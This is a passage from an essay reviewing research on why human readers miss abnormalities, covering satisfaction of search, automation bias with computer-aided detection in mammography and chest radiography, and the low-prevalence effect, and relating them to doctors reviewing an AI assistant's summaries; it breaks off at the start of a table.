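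### Do readers stop early?

Readers mostly keep searching after they find a first abnormality, despite what the name "satisfaction of search" suggests. In *Time Course of Satisfaction of Search* (Berbaum, Franken and colleagues, 1991), a typical inspection lasted 46 seconds. Readers found the nodules after 18 seconds on average and the native abnormalities after 25. They spent the same total time on images with two abnormalities, one or none. The 2015 study also found no change in inspection time.

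Readers who miss the second abnormality have usually looked at it. Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1998), in *Role of faulty visual search in the satisfaction of search effect*, tracked the eyes of 20 radiologists. When a nodule was present and the radiologists missed a native abnormality, they had looked at the area around it for an average of 9.4 seconds. That is almost as long as the 9.5 seconds they looked before reporting the abnormality when there was no nodule. The study used only ten radiographs.

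Samuel and colleagues also recorded eye movements and found that readers had looked directly at about 90% of the targets they missed. Readers gave missed nodules prolonged attention only in images with no other abnormality. When there was an obvious abnormality elsewhere, they looked at the nodule only briefly.

A long look at an abnormality could mean that the reader considered it and decided it was harmless, or that they never recognised it as potentially abnormal. To find out which, Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (2000), in *Role of faulty decision making in the satisfaction of search effect*, asked 20 readers to say aloud which features they were examining and which seemed suspicious. Most of the satisfaction-of-search errors they still made were failures of recognition. When readers talked through their search, the usual drop in detection accuracy disappeared, though a closer comparison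 of individual misses still showed a smaller effect. Berbaum and colleagues think that describing their search made readers more deliberate.

The case for early stopping is better than all this makes it sound, because an unchanged total time can hide a change in how readers spend it. In the CT study, readers spent 9 seconds longer on the slices that contained an added nodule, and 12 seconds less on all the other slices. The total hardly changed, but the rest of the scan got less attention. (Most of these readers were trainees, so experienced radiologists might behave differently.)

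Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested early stopping more directly in *Satisfaction of search*, although not with medical images. They asked 60 members of the public to find "ghosts", semi-transparent faces hidden in photographs of forests. Some scenes contained an easy face, some a faint one, and some both. Participants had half an hour to search 60 scenes. They found the faint face 58% of the time when it was alone and 48% when there was also an easy one.

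In scenes where participants missed the faint face, they searched for 16.5 seconds before giving up if they had found nothing, and for 12.8 seconds if they had found the easy face, not counting the time they spent reporting it. Participants who generally kept searching longer after a find also showed a smaller effect, but the correlation was modest (−0.32) and accounts for about a tenth of the variation between people.

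Eighteen radiologists did a shorter version of the task, and what they had learned about searching radiographs didn't protect them from the same effect. Their detection rate for faint faces fell from 69% to 50% when an easy face was also present, and they too stopped searching sooner after finding one.

Hollingworth and colleagues did not track eye movements, so some participants may have looked straight at the faces they missed, as radiologists do with nodules. Their task also had features that probably encourage people to give up, including well-camouflaged targets and a time limit. I take the evidence as a whole to show that readers keep searching after they find something but spend somewhat less time on the rest of the image, and that on chest radiographs this lost time explains only a minority of the misses.

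### Similar targets and depleted attention

A different explanation is that finding one target biases people towards others like it, so someone who has just found a nodule keeps looking for nodules and overlooks a fracture. In a simulated baggage search with nearly 100 kinds of forbidden item, people missed fewer second items when these resembled the first, and fewest when the two were identical. But they still missed some second items identical to the first, so a bias towards similar targets can't be the only cause.

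The evidence from medical images is weaker. Radiologists reading scans of injured patients showed a smaller satisfaction-of-search effect when both fractures were minor than when one was major and one minor. That fits the similarity explanation, but a major fracture might also take up more of a reader's attention.

Adamo, Roque and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing satisfaction of search in virtual mammograms for experienced and novice searchers*, varied the similarity between first and second lesions by placing simulated masses and calcifications in computer-generated breast images. Novices found 37% of second lesions that matched the first and only 19% of those that did not. Among 34 people with experience of breast imaging, the figures were 29% and 30%. Both groups found matching lesions faster, so the first find seemed to steer their search, but for the experienced readers it affected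 how quickly they found a second lesion more than whether they found it.

The remaining explanation is that the first target uses up attention or working memory (the small amount of information a person can hold in mind), which leaves less for the second. Adamo and colleagues list several findings that support this. People are more likely to miss a second target if their eyes reach it within about half a second of the first. Clutter around a second target makes it harder to find, but the same clutter doesn't have this effect on a target that appears alone. Removing the first target from the screen once someone has found it reduces misses, perhaps because they no longer need to remember where it was.

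However, in *The Role of Working Memory in Dual-Target Visual Search*, Gorbunova, Kozlov and colleagues (2019) gave people a separate memory task during the search. If a shortage of working memory caused the misses, the extra load should have produced more of them, but it had no effect in three experiments. A lapse of half a second also seems too short to explain why a radiologist fails to recognise an abnormality after looking at it for nine seconds. Nobody has tested the explanation explicitly in radiology.

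Adamo and colleagues try to unite the three explanations by proposing that the first target becomes a mental template, which occupies working memory, guides the search towards similar things and fades with time. They acknowledge that this is largely untested. The effect may well have several causes whose importance depends on the task, which would explain why each theory has some experimental support.

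### How much of the effect is arithmetic

Part of the effect in psychologists' experiments comes from the way they calculated it. They usually took the displays where people found target B first, calculated how often those people went on to find target A, and compared that rate with the detection rate for A when it appeared alone. *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses* (Becker, Anderson and Brascamp, 2020) shows that this comparison can produce an apparent effect when there is none.

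Suppose people find A 65% of the time and B 90% of the time, and finding one has no influence on finding the other. They will find both in 0.65 × 0.9 = 58.5% of displays, and only B in 0.35 × 0.9 = 31.5%. Suppose also that when they find both, they find B first four times out of five, which is 46.8% of all displays. The usual method then gives A a detection rate of

0.468 / (0.468 + 0.315) ≈ 60%.

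That seems 5 points worse than the 65% for A alone, but the whole difference comes from leaving out the displays in which people found A first, which tend to be the ones where A was easy to see.

The remedy is to compare the observed rate with the 60% that chance predicts instead of with 65%. When Becker and colleagues did this for two of their own experiments, with 59 students in all, a statistically significant effect disappeared. In data from another laboratory, an earlier remedy, which compared each two-target display with matching one-target displays, had reduced the effect only from 1.63 standard deviations to 1.50. The new comparison reduced it to 0.95, which was still significant.

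The correction matters less for the radiology experiments. Berbaum's design counts every detection of the fracture, whether before or after the nodule was found, so it doesn't discard the easy cases. But it can't show whether finding the nodule caused the misses or whether the nodule's presence alone was enough.

Readers in the virtual mammogram study found 52% of single lesions but only 30% of second ones, one of the largest effects reported. The study used matching images, which Becker and colleagues consider an incomplete remedy, so the true gap is probably smaller than 22 points. Experienced readers did no better overall than novices, which suggests that the task didn't draw much on their clinical skill. Hollingworth and colleagues applied the newer correction to their forest scenes. Members of the public found 46% of faint faces after an easy one, compared with a corrected prediction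 of 55%. Radiologists found 47%, compared with a prediction of 66%, but with so few participants that gap could easily be several points too large or too small.

### Attempts to prevent the effect

Readers in the experiment who talked through their search may have protected themselves by making up an informal list of things to look at, which suggested that a formal checklist might help. Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (2006), in *Can a Checklist Reduce SOS Errors in Chest Radiography?*, gave 20 readers a checklist and the same set of radiographs. Adding a nodule no longer had a detectable effect on accuracy, but average accuracy (the area under the ROC curve) was 0.68, compared with 0.75 for the readers who had talked. With the checklist, readers seemed to do worse on all the images instead of only some, and the researchers advised against using it.

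Readers in that experiment had to look away from the image to use the list. In *The Influence of a Vocalized Checklist on Detection of Multiple Abnormalities* (Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues, 2016), 20 radiologists worked through a spoken checklist instead, so they could keep their eyes on the screen. Adding a nodule still made them much more reluctant to report other abnormalities (P < .001). (Adamo and colleagues write that checklists "did affect" these errors, but the original experiments suggest that a "not" is missing.)

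The 2006 paper suggests that talking helps, and a checklist doesn't, because readers who describe their search can follow their own strategy, while a checklist imposes someone else's. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers compared groups from two separate experiments, so other differences between the groups might have contributed to the result.

Tools that draw attention to possible abnormalities have not solved the problem either. In one study, contrast dye, which makes some abnormalities stand out, increased satisfaction-of-search errors, possibly because readers neglected the areas the dye left dark. Berbaum and Caldwell found in *Does Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Lung Tumors Change Satisfaction of Search* that even computer marks that always pointed to the nodule, with no false alarms, did not counteract the effect.

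### Finding one error in an AI's output

Suppose the summary of our patient's record gives the wrong dose of a heart drug and leaves out the penicillin allergy. If satisfaction of search carries over to checking summaries, a doctor who spots the wrong dose becomes less likely to notice the missing allergy. No published experiment seems to test this. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes a radiologist who confirms a lesion flagged by an AI system, stops searching and misses another in the opposite breast, but only as an illustration.

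Researchers could use Berbaum's design with little change, giving doctors the same summary with and without the wrong dose and comparing how often the doctors notice that the allergy is missing. They would also need to include complete summaries, to measure how often doctors report omissions that aren't there.

There are reasons to expect that correcting a wrong dose would make the doctor less likely to catch a missing allergy. The correction takes time and attention that the doctor could have spent on the rest of the record. It might also set them looking for other wrong numbers, which wouldn't help them notice an omission. And after sending the summary back once, they might not bother to raise a smaller doubt about what it leaves out.

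But the effect could reverse when a doctor checks an AI assistant's summary, because a doctor who finds a wrong dose learns that the assistant makes mistakes, whereas a radiologist who finds a nodule learns about the patient. In Lijo's model of checking, a worker who doubles their estimate of the error rate should spend about 3.5 minutes longer on each draft, if a defect takes 5 minutes to find on average. Psychologists have also found that people who expect a second target search for longer after finding the first. Finding one error might therefore make a reviewer more careful, and only an experiment can show whether this outweighs satisfaction of search.

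Unlike a radiologist, a reviewer of AI output can also reject the whole output and ask for another. The danger of missing other errors is greatest when the reviewer fixes the error they found and approves the rest.

The eye-tracking results probably apply to reviewing AI output more reliably than the satisfaction-of-search effect does, because they concern how people recognise things rather than how they react to finding something. A doctor can have the page with the allergy open and still miss it. A log of which pages a reviewer opened, or how long they spent on each, would therefore be poor evidence that they had checked them.

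However, satisfaction of search can't explain the original penicillin case, because all twelve sentences in that summary were correct and the doctor had no first error to find.

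## Experiments on readers given incomplete or wrong machine marks

The doctor in the penicillin case had twelve links to follow, and none led to the allergy. Radiologists who use computer-aided detection are in a similar position, because the software marks some places in an image and not others. Experimenters can choose which places to mark, so they can measure how well readers find unmarked abnormalities.

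### Correct marks that leave something out

Berbaum and Caldwell tested the most favourable case for such software, in which every mark is right. They gave 16 readers 57 chest radiographs, half of which showed some natural abnormality, with and without an added and correctly marked lung nodule. Readers reported more nodules than in an earlier experiment without marks (49 versus 43).

Readers with marks were still less accurate on the other abnormalities when the nodule was present, with the ROC area falling from 0.68 to 0.65. This small drop did not differ significantly from the drop in the earlier experiment, so the nodule alone could have caused it. Readers with marks also seemed to want more evidence than readers without marks before reporting anything else (P = .052), which may mean that they searched less for the other abnormalities.

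To isolate the effect of the marks, an experimenter has to show people the same images with and without them. Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024) did this in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* with 163 people, nearly all recruited online. Participants looked for a rotated T among rotated Ls, partly hidden by grey noise that imitates breast tissue. Each image held 12 letters, and a third of the images contained a T.

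One group saw no marks. A second group saw a red circle on every image that contained a T. The circle was around the T 75% of the time and around a wrong letter the other 25%. This group also saw a circle around a wrong letter on half of the images without a T. For a third group, the circle was around the T only 25% of the time. Participants knew that the circle was sometimes wrong, but not how often.

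| | No marks | 75% of targets marked | 25% of targets marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| All targets found | 63% | 78% | 67% |
| Found when the circle was on the target | – | 89% | 84% |
| Found when the circle was on a wrong letter | – | 42% | 62% |
| Time taken to say correctly that there was no target, on images with a circle | 4.4 s (same images, no circle) | 3.3 s | 4.5 s |

Marks that were usually right made people much worse at finding unmarked targets. People also used marks that were usually wrong, and found a circled T faster than they would have unaided, but those marks did no measurable harm.

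People with the reliable marks gave up sooner even on images without a circle (after 3.5 seconds, compared with 4.4 in the group that never saw circles). They had apparently got into the habit of searching less, and a circle shortened the search a little further.

Some of this was reasonable, because a misplaced circle was a reason to stop early in the group with reliable marks and to keep looking in the group with unreliable ones. Each person saw 300 images. With the reliable marks, 125 of those had a circle around a wrong letter, and only 25 of the 125 (20%) had a T somewhere else. With the unreliable marks, the figure was 75 out of 175 (43%). Without any marks, the chance that an image contained a T was 33%. Participants had roughly learned this, and put the two chances at 23% and 37%. (The paper gives the correct answers as 12.5% and 37.5%, but those are shares of all images with a circle,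 including those where it was on the T.) Still, as Moher and colleagues point out, searching the rest of the image properly would only have taken more time, and that was about a second per image.

### How a net gain can hide a loss

The 78% in the table is an average over two kinds of target:

0.75 × 89% + 0.25 × 42% ≈ 77%.

(The small difference from 78% probably comes from rounding and from averaging over people.) If 75 of 100 targets are marked, people find about 19.5 more of those 75 than they would without marks (75 × (0.89 − 0.63) = 19.5). They find about 5 fewer of the other 25 (25 × (0.63 − 0.42) = 5.25), so the net gain is about 14 targets. If all targets matter equally, it is right to compare only the totals and recommend the marks.

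With marks, people miss fewer targets overall but more of those the software fails to mark. Without marks, they miss 37 of the 100 targets, including about 9 of the 25 that the software would have failed to mark. With marks, they miss only 23, but 14 or 15 of these are among the 25. Nearly two-thirds of the remaining misses are therefore targets that the software missed too. If the person is there to catch what the software misses, the relevant catch rate is 42%, which is lower than it was without the software.

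The net gain would also become a net loss if an unmarked target mattered more than about 3.7 times as much as a marked one (19.5 / 5.25). This could happen in medicine if software reliably marks slow-growing cancers but tends to miss aggressive ones.

The 42% catch rate for unmarked targets may not hold for better or worse software, because participants adapted to the marks they got. They adapted well enough that even the unreliable marks did no net harm. If the software had marked 95% of targets, participants might have caught less than 42% of the rest, but the experiment didn't test that rate.

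Several features of the design limit what it says about radiologists. The participants had no medical training and nothing much at stake, and were looking for letters. Targets were present in a third of the images, far more often than in screening. The experimenters misplaced the circles at random, whereas real software probably fails more often on images that people also find difficult. Finally, every image with a T had a circle somewhere, so all the missed targets in the experiment came with a mark pointing to the wrong place. It doesn't show what people do when the software marks nothing at all. (An image without a circle never contained a T. Participants did not seem to notice, since they put the chance at 18 to 27%.)

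In an earlier experiment of this type, described by Moher and colleagues, Trafton Drew, Corbin Cunningham and Jeremy Wolfe tracked people's eyes as they searched images with red circles, some on targets and some not. People were more likely to miss a target when a circle was on something else, and they looked at less of the image when it had circles. Drew said in AuntMinnie's *CAD may lead to incomplete searching of images* that the circles helped people find marked targets about as much as they hindered them in finding unmarked ones, although the team had designed its marks to be about as good as those of a good commercial system.

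### How marks change a radiologist's search

In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers and colleagues recorded the eye movements of radiologists reading mammograms. With AI support, the radiologists spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. According to Hall (2025), 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, and the area under the ROC curve was 4% higher with AI, while sensitivity, specificity and reading time did not change. The researchers call the search with AI more efficient, which is fair as long as the software has marked the right areas.

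*Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite in chest radiographs. Three radiologists read 180 images with boxes around suspicious areas, then read them again without the boxes at least two weeks later. When the box was correct, they looked at the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner, but they spent 4.9 seconds longer on the whole image and their gaze covered about 10 percentage points more of the lungs.

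That is encouraging, but the reading with boxes always came first, so the radiologists may have worked faster once they were used to the task. The gaze results also cover only the images with a correct box, so they don't show how the radiologists searched when the software had missed something.

The accuracy figures do include such images, and the three radiologists' results differed widely. In 12 images with a lesion and no box, one radiologist found 8 of the lesions without the software and only 2 with it. The other two did slightly better with it, going from 7 to 8 and from 5 to 7. The radiologist who did worse also agreed with 99% of the correct boxes and typically took about 5 seconds per image, while the other two took 13 to 15. Three people are too few to show how common such a reader is, but an average over many readers could easily hide a few like this one.

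### When the software misses a cancer

The penicillin summary is closer to an image where the software has marked nothing than to one with a mark in the wrong place, which a reader could at least disagree with. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, tested this situation with professional readers from UK breast screening centres. Twenty of them read 60 sets of mammograms with the help of CAD and decided whether to recall each woman for further tests. Half of the women had cancer, and the researchers had chosen cases so that the software missed 20 of the 30 cancers. The results were so poor that the researchers asked 19 other readers to read the same cases without CAD.

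| Share of correct decisions | Without CAD | With CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers, no marks anywhere (9 cases) | 46% | 21% |
| Cancers, marks only in the wrong places (11) | 66% | 53% |
| Cancers, correctly marked (10) | 90% | 81% |
| Normal, with false marks (12) | 87% | 92% |
| Normal, no marks (18) | 88% | 94% |

Readers with CAD recognised fewer than half as many of the entirely unmarked cancers as readers without it. The loss was smaller, but still statistically significant, when the software had marked the wrong places. Experienced readers who re-examined the films knowing where to look thought six of the cancers may have been invisible. Excluding those six, readers recognised 54% of the unmarked cancers without CAD and 33% with it, so invisible cancers do not explain the gap.

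The researchers did not assign readers to the two groups at random, which weakens the comparison. The group with CAD included more radiologists (12 of 20, compared with 6 of 19), so a lack of qualifications probably doesn't explain its worse results. But readers with CAD recalled fewer women in every row of the table, including women whose cancers the software had marked correctly, which could reflect a general difference in caution between the groups.

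For the cases without marks, a signal detection analysis that treats each group as a single reader gives a detection accuracy (d′) of 1.07 without CAD and 0.75 with it, and a reporting threshold (c) of 0.64 without CAD and 1.18 with it. If we exclude the possibly invisible cancers and use the same figures for normal cases, the accuracy gap shrinks to 1.28 against 1.11, but the threshold gap remains nearly as wide. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from readers being more reluctant to recall women when the software had marked nothing. These are rough calculations from pooled percentages, and the study did not report them.

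They fit one of the two explanations that Alberdi and colleagues consider, both of which count as automation bias. Readers may have paid less attention to images without marks, and so never noticed the cancer. Or they may have noticed something ambiguous and taken the missing mark as a sign that it was harmless. The software's makers didn't intend this second use, since the marks only show places worth inspecting, not whether they are harmful.

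Readers had some reason to treat a missing mark as evidence. The software placed about two marks on the average case, most of them false, so a case with no marks was unusual and probably normal. All 20 readers with CAD had used the software in an earlier trial, where each set of 60 cases contained one or two unmarked cancers and six to eleven unmarked normal cases. The new set contained nine unmarked cancers and 18 unmarked normal cases. The readers were relying on a rule that had worked before, and nobody told them it had become much less reliable.

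The readers don't seem to have noticed on their own that the software was missing more cancers. Ten of the 20 returned a questionnaire afterwards. Four of them thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, although the proportion had risen from about 30% to two-thirds. Five thought the marks were more useful than before, because there were fewer distracting ones. This is a bad sign for any plan that relies on users to notice when a system starts leaving more out. Readers can notice a missing mark only if they find the cancer themselves, whereas false marks annoy them because they have to dismiss each one.

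In a more recent study, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience read 60 mammograms without AI, then read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. Comparing each reader with themselves removes the problem of unequal groups. For the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

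Eye tracking showed that the readers also made slightly fewer fixations (pauses of the gaze) in these cases, 0.44 per second instead of 0.47. The fixation rate fell by about 6%, while sensitivity fell by almost half. This rate doesn't show how much of the breast a reader looked at, so readers may still have searched less thoroughly. But the small change fits better with readers who saw the cancer and dismissed it than with readers who barely looked.

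### When the software gives a wrong verdict

Some systems classify the whole image, whether or not they also mark places in it. If such a system calls an image with a tumour "normal", it has made a wrong statement, like a summary that says "no known drug allergies" about a patient with a drug allergy.

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (2023), Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues showed radiologists 90 chest radiographs, half from patients with lung cancer, and asked whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. The radiologists read the images once without AI and three more times with what they believed were different AI programs. The researchers had written all the AI verdicts themselves and made 12 of them wrong, labelling four cancers "normal" and eight healthy patients "abnormal".

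The radiologists missed the four mislabelled cancers in 2.7% of readings without AI and in 20.7% to 33.0% with it, depending on how the researchers presented the AI's verdict. They asked for unnecessary scans of the eight mislabelled healthy patients in 51.4% of readings without AI and in 80.5% to 86.0% with it. The reading without AI always came first, but the radiologists had not simply become worse over time, because they did better with AI whenever its verdict was correct.

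The direction of these effects is fairly convincing, but their size is very uncertain. Only five radiologists were left after the researchers excluded a sixth, who had seen through the cover story. Five people reading four cancers make 20 decisions per session, so one changed decision moves the miss rate by about 5 points. The 95% confidence interval for the 2.7% runs from 0.4% to 16.0%.

Bernstein and colleagues also varied how the AI's verdicts were presented. Radiologists asked for unnecessary scans slightly more often when they thought the verdict would stay in the patient's file than when they thought the researchers would delete it (86.0% versus 80.5%). Perhaps people are reluctant to overrule a machine if a lawyer could later find a record of it. Radiologists missed fewer of the mislabelled cancers when images labelled "abnormal" had a box around the suspicious area (20.7% versus 33.0%),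 which is surprising because the mislabelled images had no box. The researchers suggest that the boxes saved effort on other images. But the session with boxes always came last, and the difference amounts to two or three decisions.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested whether experience protects readers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

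| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists with different levels of experience did about equally well when the machine's suggestion was right, so a test limited to such cases would have missed the effect of experience. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists rated more than twice as many mammograms correctly as inexperienced ones, but they still got most of them wrong.

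These gaps overstate the harm from wrong suggestions. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the study compares wrong advice with right advice, and right advice presumably raised the scores in the middle column. The unaided rate for the same mammograms would probably lie between the two. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that the ratings had no consequences for patients. It concludes that the experiment shows radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice but doesn't measure how much harm such advice does in routine screening.

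Sánchez also describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced their diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Part of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be the ordinary influence of any second opinion, human or machine.

### Are false alarms easier to resist than missing marks?

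False marks might mislead readers less than missing ones, because a reader can dismiss a false mark by checking one place but has to search the whole image to find an unmarked cancer.

Four of the studies measured both kinds of error with and without the software. The rows below give the results of Alberdi, Taib, Bernstein and Matsumoto and their colleagues, in that order. For the mammogram study with 39 readers, the missed abnormalities column covers only cancers without any marks.

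| | Abnormalities that readers missed when the software missed them: without → with software | Normal cases that readers called abnormal when the software gave a false alarm: without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, 39 readers | 54% → 79% | 13% → 8% |
| Mammograms, 10 readers | 29% → 61% | 79% → 61% |
| Chest radiographs, 5 readers | 2.7% → 20.7–33.0% | 51.4% → 80.5–86.0% |
| Chest radiographs, 3 readers | 44% → 53% | 14% → 36% |

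The two mammography studies support the idea. Missing marks did serious harm but false marks did none, and in one study readers made fewer false alarms when shown false marks. The chest studies do not support it, because false marks misled readers at least as much as missing marks did, measured in percentage points. For the five readers, the comparison depends on the scale. At the upper end of the ranges, their odds of a miss rose about 18-fold and their odds of a false alarm about 6-fold. In the last row, one radiologist accounts for five of the eight additional false alarms and for the whole increase in misses.

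The mammography result is odd at face value, because it is hard to see why a false mark would help a reader recognise a normal breast. Readers may have found the marks reassuring. The AI system in Taib and colleagues' study marked any area with a suspicion score of at least 10 out of 100, and AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram with three marks, two scored at 35% and one at 10%. Six of the ten readers wrongly picked out an area for recall on that mammogram without AI, but only two did so with it. A reader worried about one of those areas could have taken a score of 35% to mean "probably fine", even though the statistics counted the mark as a false alarm.

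Another possibility is that the readers had become more reluctant to recall anyone by the second round, when they all used AI. That would both lower their sensitivity on the missed cancers and raise their specificity on the false marks. The readers who used CAD in the 2004 study showed the same general reluctance.

The editorial that accompanied the study was more confident. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the radiologist Paola Clauser said readers judged false marks well but were susceptible when the AI missed a cancer. That fairly describes these ten readers, who had little experience of using AI, but not the radiologists who saw a verdict of "abnormal" from a program they had been told was accurate.

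People's learned expectations of a system probably matter more than whether its error is a false alarm or a miss. Readers of mammograms with older CAD routinely dismissed false marks and had good reason to give them little weight, whereas Bernstein's radiologists had no such experience with the supposed programs. If this is right, an assistant that rarely raises a false alarm will be more persuasive when it does. None of the experiments tested this directly. Bernstein's results give little support to the simpler idea that a precise location makes a false alarm easy to dismiss, since radiologists who saw a box still asked for unnecessary scans in 80.5% of readings.

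Even if readers are equally bad at resisting both errors, the consequences differ. A false alarm leads to further tests, which usually clear the woman, but if a cancer is missed, no one looks again until her next screening round or until she has symptoms.

According to AuntMinnie, Taib and colleagues therefore suggest that makers of AI systems give priority to avoiding misses, but without adding marks, because readers took a median of 34 seconds over cases with four or more marks and 25 seconds over cases with none. This is difficult with a given system, because the obvious way to miss fewer cancers is to mark more places. Even if a system improves without adding marks, leaving fewer cancers for the reader to catch, it may also make the reader less likely to catch them. In the experiment with letters, people found 62% of the unmarked targets when the marks covered a quarter of all targets,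 but only 42% when they covered three-quarters. Patients as a group can still benefit. In MASAI, a large randomised screening trial in Sweden, AI-supported reading found more cancers than standard reading.

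## Studies of rare errors and of reader fatigue

As an AI system improves, its reviewers have fewer errors to find, and people miss a larger share of rare things than of common ones, even with no machine involved. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. In 2005 Wolfe and two colleagues had people with no special training look for tools in cluttered images loosely modelled on X-rayed luggage. With no time limit, people missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

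Researchers have since found the effect in many other search tasks, including those involving road hazards, skin lesions and mammograms (*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*). Comparing two fingerprints may be the task most like checking a summary against its source. In *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison*, people missed 29% of targets when targets and non-targets were equally common, but 13% when targets were in the majority. Forensic science trainees did not do significantly better than novices.

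### Fifty cancers in the normal workload

*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested whether experts show the effect in their real work. Over nine months, the researchers added 100 mammograms, half of them showing a cancer, to the screening workload of a Boston hospital. They gave the cases invented names and added them slowly enough that cancers rose only from 0.3% to about 1% of what the radiologists read. Each case went to one of 14 radiologists, none of whom reported noticing anything odd. Nine months after the last case, six of the 14 read all 100 in a single session, this time knowing that it was a study.

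| | Clinic, about 1% cancers | Laboratory, 50% cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Normal cases called abnormal | 20% | 27% |
| Detection accuracy (d′) | 1.37 | 1.79 |
| Reporting threshold (c) | 0.16 | −0.28 |

Most of the cancers that the radiologists missed in the clinic were visible. In the laboratory, all six readers found 7 of the 15, and at least one reader found each of the other 8.

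The study did not report the last two rows of the table, which are rough calculations from its pooled percentages. They suggest that in the clinic the radiologists wanted more evidence before reporting a cancer and were also worse at telling cancers from normal cases. If only their threshold had changed, the drop in false alarms from 27% to 20% should have come with a miss rate of about 17%, not 30%. But the study had only 50 normal cases, and if the radiologists had raised 5 false alarms in the clinic instead of 10, a stricter threshold would explain nearly all of the extra misses.

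The clinic and the laboratory also differed in more than prevalence, which is a bigger problem. Evans and colleagues reply that any other cause would have to make radiologists miss more cancers when they believed a real patient was at risk. Motivation seems unlikely to have that effect, but interruptions or a queue of other cases seem more plausible. A clean test is hardly possible, because radiologists would notice at once if 10% of their screening cases had cancer, and a laboratory study at 1% would require them to read thousands of normal mammograms.

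David Gur and colleagues varied prevalence in a laboratory and found no effect on radiologists' area under the ROC curve. When they reanalysed the data, however, they found that the radiologists' confidence ratings had shifted with prevalence, which is consistent with a change in threshold but not in accuracy. Wolfe suggests that rarity might account for about half of the cancers missed in screening. That is probably an upper estimate, since it attributes the whole difference between the clinic and the laboratory to prevalence.

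### Why people miss rare targets

According to Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a leading explanation of the effect is that rarity changes both the threshold for reporting a target and how long people search before they give up. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes evidence for both: when targets are rare, people look at fewer of the objects in each image and are slower to call anything a target. Early stopping can't be essential, though, because *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* concludes that it doesn't explain the effect in searches of moving displays.

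Some misses in the laboratory happen because people press the wrong key. In 2007 Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, repeated Wolfe's experiment with 20 people and let half of them press a key to reverse their previous answer. As the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 2%, misses rose from 10% to 31% without the key but only from 4% to 10% with it. The smaller rise was not statistically significant, though ten people per group is too few to show that it was chance. Fleck and Mitroff conclude that people had often seen the target but were already in the rhythm of answering "no". They doubt that such mistakes matter in radiology, where a reader typically spends 30 to 90 seconds on an image. These mistakes probably matter even less to someone reading a report.

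A search in which people have to uncover things for themselves is a better model of going through a patient's record. In *No stone unturned*, Dewis, Metcalf and colleagues (2026) had about 100 people look for a letter T on the faces of virtual cubes, which they turned with a mouse. The T was present in 10% of trials for one group and 50% for the other. In trials without a T, both groups uncovered about 95% of the faces and took equally long, although the researchers had expected people to uncover fewer faces when the T was rare. People still missed the T more often when it was rare, and in 92% of those misses it had been in view.

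The researchers suspect that participants applied a stricter threshold, perhaps combined with the difficulty of handling and inspecting objects at the same time. The effect was weaker than in ordinary visual search, and a prevalence of 10% is not very low. But like the studies of radiologists' eye movements, the result suggests that people can open every page of a record and still miss what is on it.

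Boredom may also help explain why people miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a T among Ls, and after a quarter of the images asked whether they had been thinking about the search. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, especially if targets were rare. Once the researchers accounted for mind wandering, knowing how rare targets were did little to improve their predictions of misses. They cautiously conclude that mind wandering explains much, but not all, of the effect of rarity.

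Missing a T may have led people to report mind wandering, as well as resulting from it. When targets were rare, people reported more mind wandering after images that contained a T, but not clearly more after images without one. They couldn't have known which kind of image was coming, so boredom should have affected both. Perhaps finding a T makes people feel that they were concentrating, so they report less mind wandering than when they miss it.

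The prevalence effect also seems to depend on feedback. Someone who hears "correct" after each of a hundred "nothing there" answers learns that targets are rare and raises their threshold for reporting one. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on spotting road hazards, identifying abnormal blood cells and matching unfamiliar faces in which the effect appeared only when people received feedback. In some classification tasks without feedback, people instead lowered their threshold and began to count milder cases as examples of the rare category.

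People checking an AI assistant's work rarely find out what they missed, so they may show a smaller prevalence effect than people in the laboratory. But radiologists also get only partial feedback, and those in Boston still missed 30% of the cancers.

### A thousand outputs

The table compares 1,000 outputs from an assistant that makes an error in half of them with 1,000 from an assistant that makes an error in 1%. It assumes that people checking AI output miss errors at the same rates as the Boston radiologists missed cancers, except in the last column, which assumes that rarity has no effect on reviewers.

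| | 50% errors | 1% errors | 1% errors, miss rate unchanged |
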